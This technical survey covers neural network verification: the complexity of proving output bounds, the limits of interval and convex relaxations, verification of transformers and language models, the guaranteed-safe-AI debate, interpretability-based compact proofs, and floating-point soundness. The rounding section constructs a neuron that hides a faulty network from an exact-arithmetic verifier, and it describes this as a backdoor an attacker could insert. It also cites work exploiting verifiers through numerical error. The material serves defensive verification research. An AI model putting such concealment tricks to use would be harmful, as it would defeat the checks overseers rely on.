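Penalizing broken constraints during training doesn't always reduce the violations. In the experiment with 50 training points, Min and Azizan also trained a network with such a penalty. Its largest violation on the test inputs averaged 3.70 over five runs, compared with 3.16 for the plain network.

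## What high dimension and non-linearity cost

Verifying some output bounds takes exponential time, and faster methods often give bounds too loose to prove the specification. Researchers have proved that part of this difficulty is unavoidable in the worst case. They have only observed the rest in the networks they have tried so far, so better algorithms or different training might reduce it.

### Finding a violation is NP-complete

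*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that deciding whether any input breaks an output bound is NP-complete for networks with ReLUs or other piecewise linear activation functions.

A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a ReLU network, the certificate can be a list of which ReLUs return 0 and which return their input. A computer can then use linear programming to check whether any input fits the list and breaks the bound, as in the final cases of branch and bound. The problem is difficult because of the number of possible lists, so it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

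A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists expect none exists.

To prove that networks are this hard, Sälzer and Lange translate a standard NP-complete puzzle, 3SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each with three parts joined by "or". One of their examples has four variables and three clauses:

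(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

The network's inputs a, b, c and d lie between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true. Its output is S − P1 − P2 − P3, with

S = |a − 0.5| + |b − 0.5| + |c − 0.5| + |d − 0.5|

P1 = ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

P2 = ReLU(1 − (1 − a) − b − (1 − c))

P3 = ReLU(1 − (1 − b) − c − d)

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so one hidden layer of 11 ReLUs is enough.

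S reaches its maximum of 2 only if every input is 0 or 1. At such inputs, P1 is a penalty of 1 if all three parts of the first clause are false, and 0 otherwise. P2 and P3 do the same for the other clauses. The output therefore reaches 2 only at a solution of the puzzle. The input (0, 1, 1, 0) gives 2, so making only B and C true solves the puzzle. The input (0, 0, 0, 0) makes the first clause false, so the output is 1.

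If a puzzle with n variables has no solution, the network's output is at most n/2 − 1, even on fractional inputs. Rounding any input to the nearest combination of 0s and 1s gives a point where some clause fails. Moving back to the original input lowers S by the total distance moved, and lowers that clause's penalty by at most the same amount (assuming each clause mentions three different variables). If the puzzle has a solution, the network's maximum is n/2. A verifier that could always decide in polynomial time whether the output stays below a limit halfway between these values would therefore solve every 3SAT puzzle in polynomial time.

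Katz and colleagues published an earlier version of this proof with Reluplex. Its conclusion was right, but it contained two mistakes, which Sälzer and Lange repaired. The earlier proof used an input that breaks the bound as its certificate, but didn't show that such an input always has a short description. The proof also used a component that should have accepted only inputs near 0 or 1, but accepted everything in between.

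Restricting the networks doesn't help much. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even if all weights and biases are limited to one negative number, 0 and one positive number. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verifying a single upper limit on a single output of a network with one hidden layer is coNP-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard for proving that no violation exists. This holds whatever the limit is, and for every input set that contains an open region.

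An approximate range is hard to compute too. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, study networks whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Estimating both ends of the output range to within 0.5 is trivial, because 0.5 always works as the estimate for each. They show that guaranteeing any smaller error is harder than solving NP-complete problems, under a standard assumption of complexity theory.

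### Whether trained networks are hard

NP-completeness describes how running time grows in the hardest cases, and doesn't give a running time for any particular network. The weights in the 3SAT construction are chosen to encode a logical formula. Training doesn't choose weights this way, and none of these theorems shows that trained networks are equally hard to verify.

The ACAS Xu results suggest that some verification problems are much easier than the worst case, because Reluplex had to examine only a tiny fraction of the theoretically possible cases. Training also affects the difficulty. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes an exact verifier that was fast on networks trained with a relaxation-based loss but much slower on normally trained ones.

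*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that, for exact verification, hard networks are not just rare coincidences that a slight change in the weights would remove. It remains open which properties of trained networks make some of them easy to verify.

### Counting cells and counting cases

Even plain intervals can give tight bounds if a verifier splits the input set into small cells. On cells of width w, the interval rules prove that N's output is at most 2 + w. In the worst cell both ReLUs are active, and the x2 terms should cancel but instead leave an error of w. Cells of width 0.5 are therefore small enough to prove the declared limit of 2.5, and 16 of them cover N's input square.

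A network that takes a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. Dividing each input's range into four intervals gives 4^784 cells, or about 10^472, which is too many for any computer to check one by one.

A verifier doesn't have to cut every input. N's error comes only from the width of the cell in the x2 direction, so four strips across x2 prove the same limit as the 16 cells. Choosing the cuts well can save a lot of work if only a few inputs matter. If they all matter, the cells may also have to be smaller, because the errors from different inputs add up.

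For example, suppose a network adds the outputs of 392 copies of N, each with its own two inputs. The true maximum is 784 and the declared limit is 784.5, so the margin is still 0.5. The sum of the 392 interval errors must fit within that margin, so each strip must be 392 times narrower. Each copy then needs 1,568 strips, and the number of combinations exceeds 10^1,252.

Splitting on neurons avoids this count. The condition x1 + x2 ≤ 0 divides the input set into two parts, no matter how many other inputs the network has. But each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, and the 392 copies have 784 unstable neurons, so there can be up to 2^784 cases, or about 10^236. The search that settled N in three cases would need 3^392 cases here, about 10^187, because the margin is too small to leave any copy unsettled.

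These huge numbers come from the method, since the bound itself is easy to prove. Each copy's output is at most 2, so the sum is at most 784. A verifier that uses the inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 2 for each copy's hidden values proves this bound without splitting. A trained network rarely divides into separate parts like this, and the verifier has to find the useful inequalities itself.

Fixing the sign of a ReLU's input makes the ReLU linear, but a sigmoid stays curved however many times its input interval is split. Halving the interval shrinks the gap between the sigmoid's upper and lower linear bounds to roughly a quarter, but the gap never reaches zero. A search can still finish if the declared limit is above the true maximum, but it may run forever if the two are equal.

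#### Whether a cleverer search exists

The ReLUs of a network divide the input space into regions, and the network is affine within each one. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has at most 5,051 regions if it has two inputs, but can have about 7 × 10^29 if it has 50. A simple complete algorithm checks the regions one at a time, so it is practical only when the network has few inputs.

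*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the running time of such enumeration scales essentially as well as possible with the number of inputs. The proof, like others of its kind, relies on unproved but widely accepted assumptions about complexity. A network with few regions would avoid the problem, but the paper notes that this requires very specific assumptions about the network's structure, and that nobody knows which would be natural or whether networks trained on real data satisfy them.

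### What intervals cannot prove

A method that computes one bound and stops avoids the exponential search, but there are true bounds that it can never prove.

Suppose a network with one input must return a negative number at −2, a positive one at 0 and a negative one at 2. The function 1 − |x| does this, and stays positive everywhere between −1 and 1. As a network, it is

1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

On the interval from −r to r, the true minimum is 1 − r. The interval rules treat the two ReLUs as independent and give a lower bound of 1 − 2r, so they can prove the output is positive only when r is below 0.5, although it is positive for any r below 1.

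A different network could do better, but Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that no ReLU network allows intervals to verify these three points for every radius below 1. A network that is correct for all those radii must return exactly 0 at −1 and at 1, where its sign changes. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network returns the same value at two points, the computed range for some interval strictly between them includes that value. Here that value is 0, so the range cannot prove that the output is positive on that interval.

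Wang and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to contradict this one. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded input set and any error δ above 0, there is a network whose interval range on every box of inputs has both ends within δ of the corresponding ends of the function's true range. An earlier proof covered ReLUs, and theirs extends the result to sigmoids and most other common activation functions.

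The two theorems are compatible because they fix the radius and the network in different orders. Once the radius is fixed, a suitable network exists. For r = 0.9, the function 1 − |x| is never below 0.1, so a network with an error δ below 0.1 passes the check. For r = 0.99, the error must be below 0.01, which requires a different network. But for any fixed network, the interval proof fails at some radius below 1.

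The networks in Wang and colleagues' proof are also impractically large. Wang and colleagues divide the input set into a grid and build a small sub-network for each box, so the size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Estimating a network's range is computationally hard, which implies that no efficient general construction exists.

Depth also affects what interval analysis can prove. A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, but interval analysis can't prove much about it. Mirman and colleagues place points two units apart on a line, with alternating labels, and require the network to return exactly 1 or −1 at each point. With one hidden layer, interval analysis cannot prove that the labels hold within 0.5 of every point when there are nine or more points, or within 0.1 when there are 25 or more.

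The three-point theorem doesn't establish why provably robust image classifiers are so much less accurate than ordinary ones, though Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation. Certified training uses one fixed radius, and if the regions around differently labelled images don't touch, Wang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that some network can be certified. That network may be far too large to use, or training may fail to find it, but neither theorem shows how often this happens.

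### Relaxing one neuron at a time

Linear relaxations also limit how tight the bounds can be. The tightest convex region around an unstable ReLU's graph is a triangle, bounded below by the lines 0 and z and above by the upper line given earlier. Salman and colleagues prove that a large family of methods, including CROWN and zonotopes, cannot produce tighter bounds than the linear program that uses the whole triangle for every neuron. Reformulating the optimisation problem in its dual form doesn't get past this limit either.

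Salman and colleagues measured how much precision the relaxation loses on trained networks, which the theorem doesn't show. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the linear programs exactly for classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. For each image, they compared the largest change they could prove harmless using the relaxation with the smallest harmful change they could find using an attack. The harmful change was 1.5 to 5 times larger, and solving the linear programs exactly barely narrowed the gap left by a faster method. The true threshold lies between the two sizes, so a weak attack could explain part of the gap. But an exact solver also proved much larger changes harmless than the relaxation could.

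The limit applies only to methods that bound each ReLU as a function of z, the single number that enters it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it by bounding the ReLU in terms of the separate values that make up z. For N, two such bounds are

ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2

ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2

Both hold because every input is between −1 and 1. Adding them gives y ≤ 2, which matches N's true maximum and proves N's type without splitting.

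The same idea works for the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1, which a network can compute as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2):

| How the method bounds a ReLU | Maximum for max(x1, x2) | Maximum for N |
|---|---|---|
| By an interval | 2 | 4 |
| By lines in z | 1.5 | 3 |
| By lines in x1 and x2 | 1 | 2 |
| True maximum | 1 | 2 |

The number of these inequalities grows exponentially with the neuron's number of inputs, so the verifier has to search for the useful ones. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* reports experiments in which a fast algorithm based on these inequalities proved more than the best possible method restricted to triangles.

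Rewriting the network can't completely remove the error in the table's second row. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove that no ReLU network for max(x1, x2) can be bounded exactly with triangles on every box of inputs. The exact range is easy to work out by hand, though, because the function never decreases when an input rises, so its minimum and maximum are at two corners of the box. For every convex piecewise linear function of one input, such as |x|, Baader and colleagues construct a network that can be bounded exactly with triangles.

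### Relaxing whole layers

Treating neurons jointly is more precise. For a network with one hidden layer, such as N, the tightest joint relaxation is always exact. This relaxation is the smallest convex region that contains all the hidden values the network can produce, and an affine output reaches its maximum over that region at one of those values.

The guarantee fails once another layer of ReLUs follows, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show with a small network. Its two inputs lie between −1 and 1, like N's, and its first layer produces pairs (u1, u2). The possible pairs fill the triangle u1 + u2 ≤ 1, with neither value negative, plus two spikes that run along the axes as far as (2, 0) and (0, 2). The remaining layers compute

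|u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|

The true minimum output is 1, but any convex region that contains both spikes also contains the midpoint between their tips, (1, 1), where the output would be 0. A relaxation that handles one layer at a time cannot exclude this point, however many neurons it treats together. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 makes the error at least 1,000, so the error has no upper limit.

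A verifier can also relax several consecutive layers together. Mao and colleagues construct networks on which this fails by inserting layers between the two halves of a network that pass their values on unchanged. If the verifier relaxes any fixed share of the layers below 100% together, there is a network for which its bound is off by an arbitrarily large amount. The result extends to sigmoids.

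These theorems apply to a single relaxation of the whole input set, so they don't contradict the completeness of branch and bound. Joint relaxations could shorten the search. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, branch and bound with the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation needs no more cases than with triangle relaxations, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer. Each case would take longer to bound, so the total time might not fall. They leave practical algorithms for future work.

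### The largest networks with proofs

VGG-16 is the largest network in the earlier table of competition results, with 138 million parameters, but some of its requirements allowed only a single pixel to change. The requirements for the table's vision transformers were harder to settle, even though those networks have fewer than 80,000 parameters.

Current language models are far larger. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as those small transformers.

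Much of the 2026 research on transformers aims at tighter bounds, particularly for attention. Examples are *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), which optimises softmax exactly, *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026). *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies methods for dividing a large model among many processors. This allows verification of bigger networks but doesn't by itself tighten loose bounds.

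*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets out what proofs would require for BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and for models the size of GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Layer normalisation, one useful component, rescales a list of d numbers so that their average is 0 and their squares add up to d. None of the rescaled numbers can then be larger than √(d − 1) in magnitude, whatever the input. As with a clamp, this range holds by construction, so errors from earlier layers can't widen it. But the range is loose. In the smallest GPT-2, d is 768, so the limit is about 27.7, while a typical value is close to 1.

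#### Input sets made of text

The size of the input set alone makes a language model hard to verify. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 different prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can run the model but not inspect its internals may have to try every one of them. The paper concludes that practical verification needs structured input sets that a formula or a grammar can describe.

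A verifier that looks inside the model can use intervals. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the verifier can let each number vary by up to ε. Most lists in that region correspond to no token, and if ε is small, the region may contain only the original token. A proof would then cover only one sentence. The verifier can instead allow synonyms for each word. Ten words with five alternatives each give about 60 million sentences, all close in meaning to the original.

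*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues against the more general solution of making the whole model less sensitive to its input, because this restricts the selective attention that makes transformers useful, and the resulting guarantees are too weak to justify the loss in accuracy.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to be central to AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, argues that AI systems should meet safety standards at least as high as those for equally safety-critical infrastructure. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. The proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system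 meets the specification according to the model.

The car in a crosswind is a small example. The model describes the wind and the sensor error, and the specification requires the car to stay within 3 metres of the centre line. The proof depends on a range for the network's output.

The limits on verifiers are a serious obstacle if the proof has to cover the weights of a large language model, but it may not have to. A language model could propose a small controller or a single action, and a verifier could check only that. Clamping the output requires no analysis of the weights. The theorems about intervals and relaxations therefore don't refute the proposal, but they make it much more plausible for small components than for whole language models.

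Critics also object to the model of the world. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that a proof holds only for a mathematical description, and that the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to describe accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues claim a guarantee only relative to the model, and a model can allow for uncertainty, for instance by including every wind speed up to some maximum. The proof then covers all those speeds, but the controller has to be more cautious. It still doesn't cover icy roads if the model leaves them out. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest for threats that involve human behaviour or biology, and weaker for machines whose physics engineers already model well.

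Writing the specification can be just as difficult, because many tasks have no mathematical definition. People can still define some narrower requirements, such as Albarghouthi's example of a speed limit for a robot that works near people. Another requirement is consistency. For example, a network that describes a picture should never report that A is on top of B, B on top of C and C on top of A.

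More capable AI may make proofs easier to write and check. Mao and colleagues, for example, have formalised all their theorems in Lean. But a proof still needs a formal statement to prove. A requirement such as "the model never helps anyone build a weapon" would first need a formula that classifies every possible reply, and a range for the model's output numbers doesn't provide one.

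## Proving bounds from an account of how the network works

Dross and Kanig's proof in SPARK relied on knowing what each intermediate value meant. For a neural network, someone has to discover useful facts about the intermediate values after training, such as the relation h1 + h2 ≤ 2 between N's hidden values.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a network's weights to work out what algorithm it has learned. If they can describe that algorithm, they may be able to turn the description into the intermediate steps of a proof.

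### A transformer that returns the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on very small transformers. Each model takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. It has one attention layer, no ReLUs and about 8,300 weights. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, and on average the models answered 99.92% of all possible inputs correctly.

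The model's algorithm is simple. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. The model then copies the numbers it attends to into its scores for the possible answers. For the input (5, 20, 21, 10), the number 21 gets about 77% of the attention and 20 gets nearly all the rest, so 21 has the highest score. The last number also slightly affects the scores through a direct path around the attention layer.

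Gross and colleagues prove that the model answers at least a certain share of the 16.8 million possible inputs correctly. These lower bounds on accuracy are weaker than an output type, which must hold for every input. But the bounds come from counting the inputs for which the proof establishes the right answer, and in principle those inputs could serve as the precondition of an ordinary refinement type.

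Each proof combines a general theorem with a computation on the model's weights. The theorem guarantees that the computation returns a lower bound on the true accuracy for any weights. Since the theorem is short, the number of arithmetic operations in the computation measures the length of the proof. The tightness of the bound is the proved accuracy divided by the true accuracy.

The longest proof simply runs the model on every input. As *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, a record of a network's computation on one input is already a formal proof of its output there, though not an illuminating one. Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies, including these:

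| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick explained below | 2 million | 34.9% |

### From four numbers to three

The strategy that checks combinations of three numbers relies on a property of attention. Take the input (12, 30, 50, 7), and suppose the proof has to show that 50 scores higher than some wrong answer. Let w(t) be the attention weight of the number t before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Let m(t) be the lead that 50 would have if all the attention went to t, including the effect of the direct path. Ignoring the order of the numbers, 50 wins if

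w(50)·m(50) + w(12)·m(12) + w(30)·m(30) + w(7)·m(7) > 0

Now consider two simpler inputs, (12, 12, 50, 7) and (30, 30, 50, 7). The model gets them right if

w(50)·m(50) + 2·w(12)·m(12) + w(7)·m(7) > 0

w(50)·m(50) + 2·w(30)·m(30) + w(7)·m(7) > 0

The average of these two inequalities is the first one. If the model is right on both simpler inputs, it must therefore be right on the original. The proof uses this fact as follows:

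1. List the simpler inputs, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations of three numbers.
2. For each combination, assume the least favourable order. This loses little because the model hardly uses the order. Removing the part of attention that depends on it left the average accuracy almost unchanged.
3. Calculate the scores from tables prepared in advance, so that each combination needs only a short sum.
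4. Count the original inputs whose simpler versions all passed, and divide by 16.8 million.

Checking only two numbers at a time is cheaper, but it can lose the connection between quantities, as interval rules do. For example, let x, y and z each lie between 0 and 1, and consider

(x + 10y) + (z − 10y)

The true minimum is 0. Minimising each bracket separately gives −10 because it sets y to 0 in the first bracket and 1 in the second. The averaging trick moves the second bracket's average over z, which is 0.5 − 10y, into the first. The brackets become x + 0.5 and z − 0.5, and their separate minima add up to 0.

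The trick works well when one variable has little effect on a bracket, as z does here. Gross and colleagues knew from their interpretation which parts of the model met this condition. The trick doubled the accuracy they could prove, with about the same amount of computation.

### Why small errors add up

An interpretation describes a network only approximately, so a proof has to account for whatever the interpretation leaves out. In these models, the attention scores form a 64-by-64 table. One pattern, in which the score depends only on the number being attended to, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The remaining variation in the scores looks like small random noise.

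The model stores this table as a product of four matrices. One way to shorten the proof is to simplify each matrix separately and bound the combined effect of the resulting errors. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound they derived from it was too loose to be useful.

A worst-case bound has to hold even if no errors cancel. Suppose a calculation adds up 32 errors, each either 0.01 or −0.01 at random. The total could reach 0.32, but its magnitude is typically about 0.06. The worst-case bound is nearly six times the typical error, and after three matrix multiplications of this kind it is about 180 times the typical error. Multiplying the four matrices together first avoids this problem, but the shorter proof was meant to save that work.

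Knowing more about the errors makes it possible to prove higher accuracy. In another strategy, which simplifies the direct path, a cruder bound on the errors reduced the proved accuracy from 63.3% to 0.0003%. The same strategy also tended to give higher accuracy bounds for models whose attention tables were closer to the simple pattern. But Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors cancel.

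### Networks with ReLU layers

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer with a layer of 512 ReLUs. The transformer adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11. Earlier researchers had worked out what enters and leaves the ReLU layer, but not how the layer turns one into the other.

Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under a curve. With infinitely many neurons, the total would be proportional to

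cos(k(a + b − c))

where a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and k is one of a few frequencies the network has learned. The cosine is largest when c is the right answer.

This explanation gives an error bound that covers all 3,481 input pairs and takes one pass through the neurons to compute. The bound uses the identity ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, which also gave the exact formula for N. The z/2 part is linear and easy to handle separately. For the |z|/2 part, the slope of the curve has a known limit, so a rectangle's width and position determine a limit on its error. Adding up these limits gives the bound. It shows that part of the layer's output stays within a fixed distance of a known function of the inputs, so it is effectively a dependent refinement.

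The bound is loose, however. It allows errors of 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the actual errors are 3% to 5%. Excess area in one place partly cancels missing area next to it, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one ReLU layer that combine two reorderings of five objects. Their verifier takes the weights and a proposed explanation, and builds an idealised network from the explanation. It then calculates how far the right answer's score exceeds the others in the idealised network, and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the differences are too small to overturn that lead, the real network also gives the right answer. The bound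 holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it may then be useless.

The proofs ran three times as fast as trying every input, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Earlier researchers had published two conflicting explanations of such networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from either, which suggests that both were incomplete.

### Tiny models and handmade explanations

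These studies support the claim that understanding shortens proofs, but detailed understanding contributed less than the largest savings suggest. For the four-number task, checking combinations of three numbers cuts the work by a factor of about 4 million. Most of that saving comes from a property shared by all one-layer transformers without ReLUs. The more detailed account of attention saves only another factor of 16 and lowers the proved accuracy from 95% to 70%. The studies compare against brute force, so they don't show that an explanation beats the automatic verifiers described earlier.

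The advantage over brute force grows with the length of the input. For models that return the largest of 20 numbers, trying every input would take about 10^21 times as much computation as training GPT-3. Gross and colleagues proved in under two minutes that these models have an average accuracy of at least 88.4%.

Gross and colleagues only partly answer the objection that people found the explanations by hand. They interpreted one model in detail and reused the proof strategies on hundreds of others, so one explanation can apply to many networks trained for the same task. But every task had a short mathematical definition, which made the algorithm easier to recognise. Even then, they could not find a shortcut for the part of the model that copies numbers, and had to multiply out its matrices in full.

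They describe scaling to larger models as an open question and present compact proofs mainly as a measure of how well someone understands a network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also treats them as a way to assess explanations from other methods. For now, this is a more convincing use of compact proofs than proving output ranges for deployed networks.

### Explaining a proof that already exists

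Automatic verifiers can prove bounds without explaining how the network works. In *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023) tried to extract an explanation from the proofs. Their method, SuPFEx, starts with the interval the verifier computes for each neuron in the last hidden layer. It ranks the neurons by how much they could affect the result, then repeatedly tries to discard the lower-ranked half of the remaining candidates, checking each time whether the verifier can still prove robustness.

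Very few neurons were usually enough. In one classifier of handwritten digits with 1,000 neurons in that layer, SuPFEx kept an average of 5.6. Banerjee and colleagues then mapped which pixels affected the most important neuron. For ordinary networks, these included irrelevant background pixels. Certified training removed most of the background but also some meaningful parts of the object. Combining certified and adversarial training gave the clearest maps.

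A proof can therefore be valid even if the network relies on the wrong parts of an image. However, the comparison is made by looking at the maps, so it is less objective than the proofs. The selected neurons also do not give a shorter proof for the original network. SuPFEx changes the network when it discards neurons by setting their outgoing weights to zero, so a proof for the original still has to account for them.

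### Estimates in place of proofs

If worst-case errors make a proof useless, one alternative is to estimate what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out a research programme for "mechanistic" estimates, which deduce a network's average output from its structure instead of generalising from sample runs. The goal is to match or beat the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computation. The center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and it doesn't require the explanation behind an estimate to be understandable to people. The explanation could be as large as the network, and the center hopes that an algorithm can build it during training.

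For example, if N's inputs are uniformly random, x1 + x2 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2/3. If we treat this sum as a normal (bell-shaped) variable, its ReLU averages about 0.326. The same is true of x1 − x2, so we estimate N's average output as about 0.651, compared with the true average of 0.667. Random sampling would need about 1,700 runs to reach a typical error this small.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to deeper networks. Its methods also track how neurons vary together and how far their values depart from a normal distribution. On untrained ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best methods reduced the squared error by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 compared with sampling that used the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the most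 detailed versions did worse than sampling.

The method was particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 to within 30%. Sampling with that much computation would usually find no examples. Hilton (2025) explains in *Low probability estimation* that such events matter for safety because a rare failure can become much more common when the inputs change. Extending the method to trained networks is still an open problem, and Wu and colleagues expect that it will need information about how training produced the weights.

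Even a perfect estimate of the average doesn't establish an output range. The average output of M, the faulty variant of N, is 0.75, well within the range that M violates. An estimate of how often a network's output falls outside its range would be more relevant, but it could be badly wrong if its assumptions fail. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying the probabilities, which assumes that the conditions are independent, gives 10^−18. If the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

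## Carrying a proved bound into a running program

A verifier proves an output bound for a network as a mathematical function, but a program runs a particular file of weights on a particular processor. The declared type holds at run time only if the outputs computed from that file on that processor also stay within the bound. The bound must also be strong enough for its purpose. Proving that a steering command lies between two limits is of little use if commands within those limits can still steer the car off the road.

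### How rounding can turn N into M

Most verifiers treat weights and inputs as exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after each operation. A sum can therefore depend on the number format and the order of the additions. Szász and colleagues give the example 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 0 in 32-bit floats and 1 in 64-bit floats. If the computer subtracts the two large numbers first, the result is 1 in both formats.

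This effect is enough to hide M inside a network that is equal to N in exact arithmetic. M, the faulty variant of N, adds 2t to N's output, where t = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Suppose someone adds a neuron that computes

c = 2^24 + t − 2^24

and changes the output to N(x1, x2) + 2t − 2c. In exact arithmetic c equals t, so the new terms cancel, and a verifier can correctly prove that the output never exceeds 2.5. But a processor that uses 32-bit floats and adds from left to right rounds 2^24 + t to 2^24 for every t between 0 and 1. It then gets c = 0, so the program is running M, which returns 4 at (1, 1). Another processor that adds in a different order may run N.

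Training is unlikely to produce such a neuron, but an attacker could insert one as a backdoor, a hidden response to chosen inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues cite Zombori and colleagues, who built networks with backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores numerical precision.

Rounding can also invalidate proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, took a pretrained network and a complete verifier, and searched efficiently for inputs that refuted the verifier's robustness claims. They also designed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. Their counterexamples for the pretrained network were close to synthetic images constructed for the purpose. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations around unaltered test images, within the certified distance.

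Current tools still have this problem. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, ran several verifiers on nine instances with known answers from a competition benchmark. They switched off the counterexample searches that many of these tools run first. α,β-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT each reported false proofs on two of the nine instances. α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on this benchmark in the 2025 competition, but it ran there with a counterexample search and a different solver. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding, although their test doesn't exclude other bugs.

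### Outward rounding and margins

A verifier can protect its own calculations with outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. PyRAT does this on ordinary processors. Its GPU version can't, because the PyTorch library it uses gives no control over the direction of rounding.

Outward rounding can be slow because the processor has to keep switching between rounding modes. In Tsao and Talbot's test, the CPU version of PyRAT settled only one of the nine instances within the five-minute limit. Their own solver, JET, rounds outwards on a GPU as well. It gave no wrong answers but settled only two.

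Even a verifier that rounds outwards may bound only the network's output in exact arithmetic. For the disguised version of N, it could correctly prove a limit of 2.5 while the deployed network returned 4. To cover the deployed network, developers need a bound δ on how much rounding can change the output. They can then use the verifier to prove a range narrower than the required one by δ at each end.

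N needs three additions, and in 32-bit floats each can be off by at most about 1.2 × 10^−7, so δ for N is below 4 × 10^−7, far less than its margin of 0.5 at the upper limit. N has no margin at the lower limit of 0, but it doesn't need one, because a sum of two ReLUs can't round to a negative number. The same calculation gives a much larger δ for the disguised network, where rounding a number near 2^24 can change it by 1 and the output by 2.

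In a large network, worst-case rounding errors accumulate over many operations, so δ may be too large to be useful. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem for certificates that bound how fast the output can change.

### Hardware, file formats and quantised networks

Calculating δ requires knowing which operations the computer performs. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that an ONNX file doesn't specify the order of additions. The software that runs the network may split a sum across processors, merge layers, or choose between several algorithms for the same layer, and its choice can vary between runs. Converting a network to ONNX is also largely manual and unverified. A software verifier could in principle analyse the low-level code directly, but existing verifiers have difficulty with its size and complexity. Developers can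 instead fix the order of operations, or calculate a δ that holds for every order.

Quantised networks replace floats with small integers, usually 8-bit, to save memory and time. Integer addition gives the same result in any order unless it overflows, which removes one source of uncertainty. But quantising a network changes the function it computes. If a converter rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 1/64, each weight can change by up to 1/128. For a neuron that receives 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, the weighted sum can then change by up to about 6.

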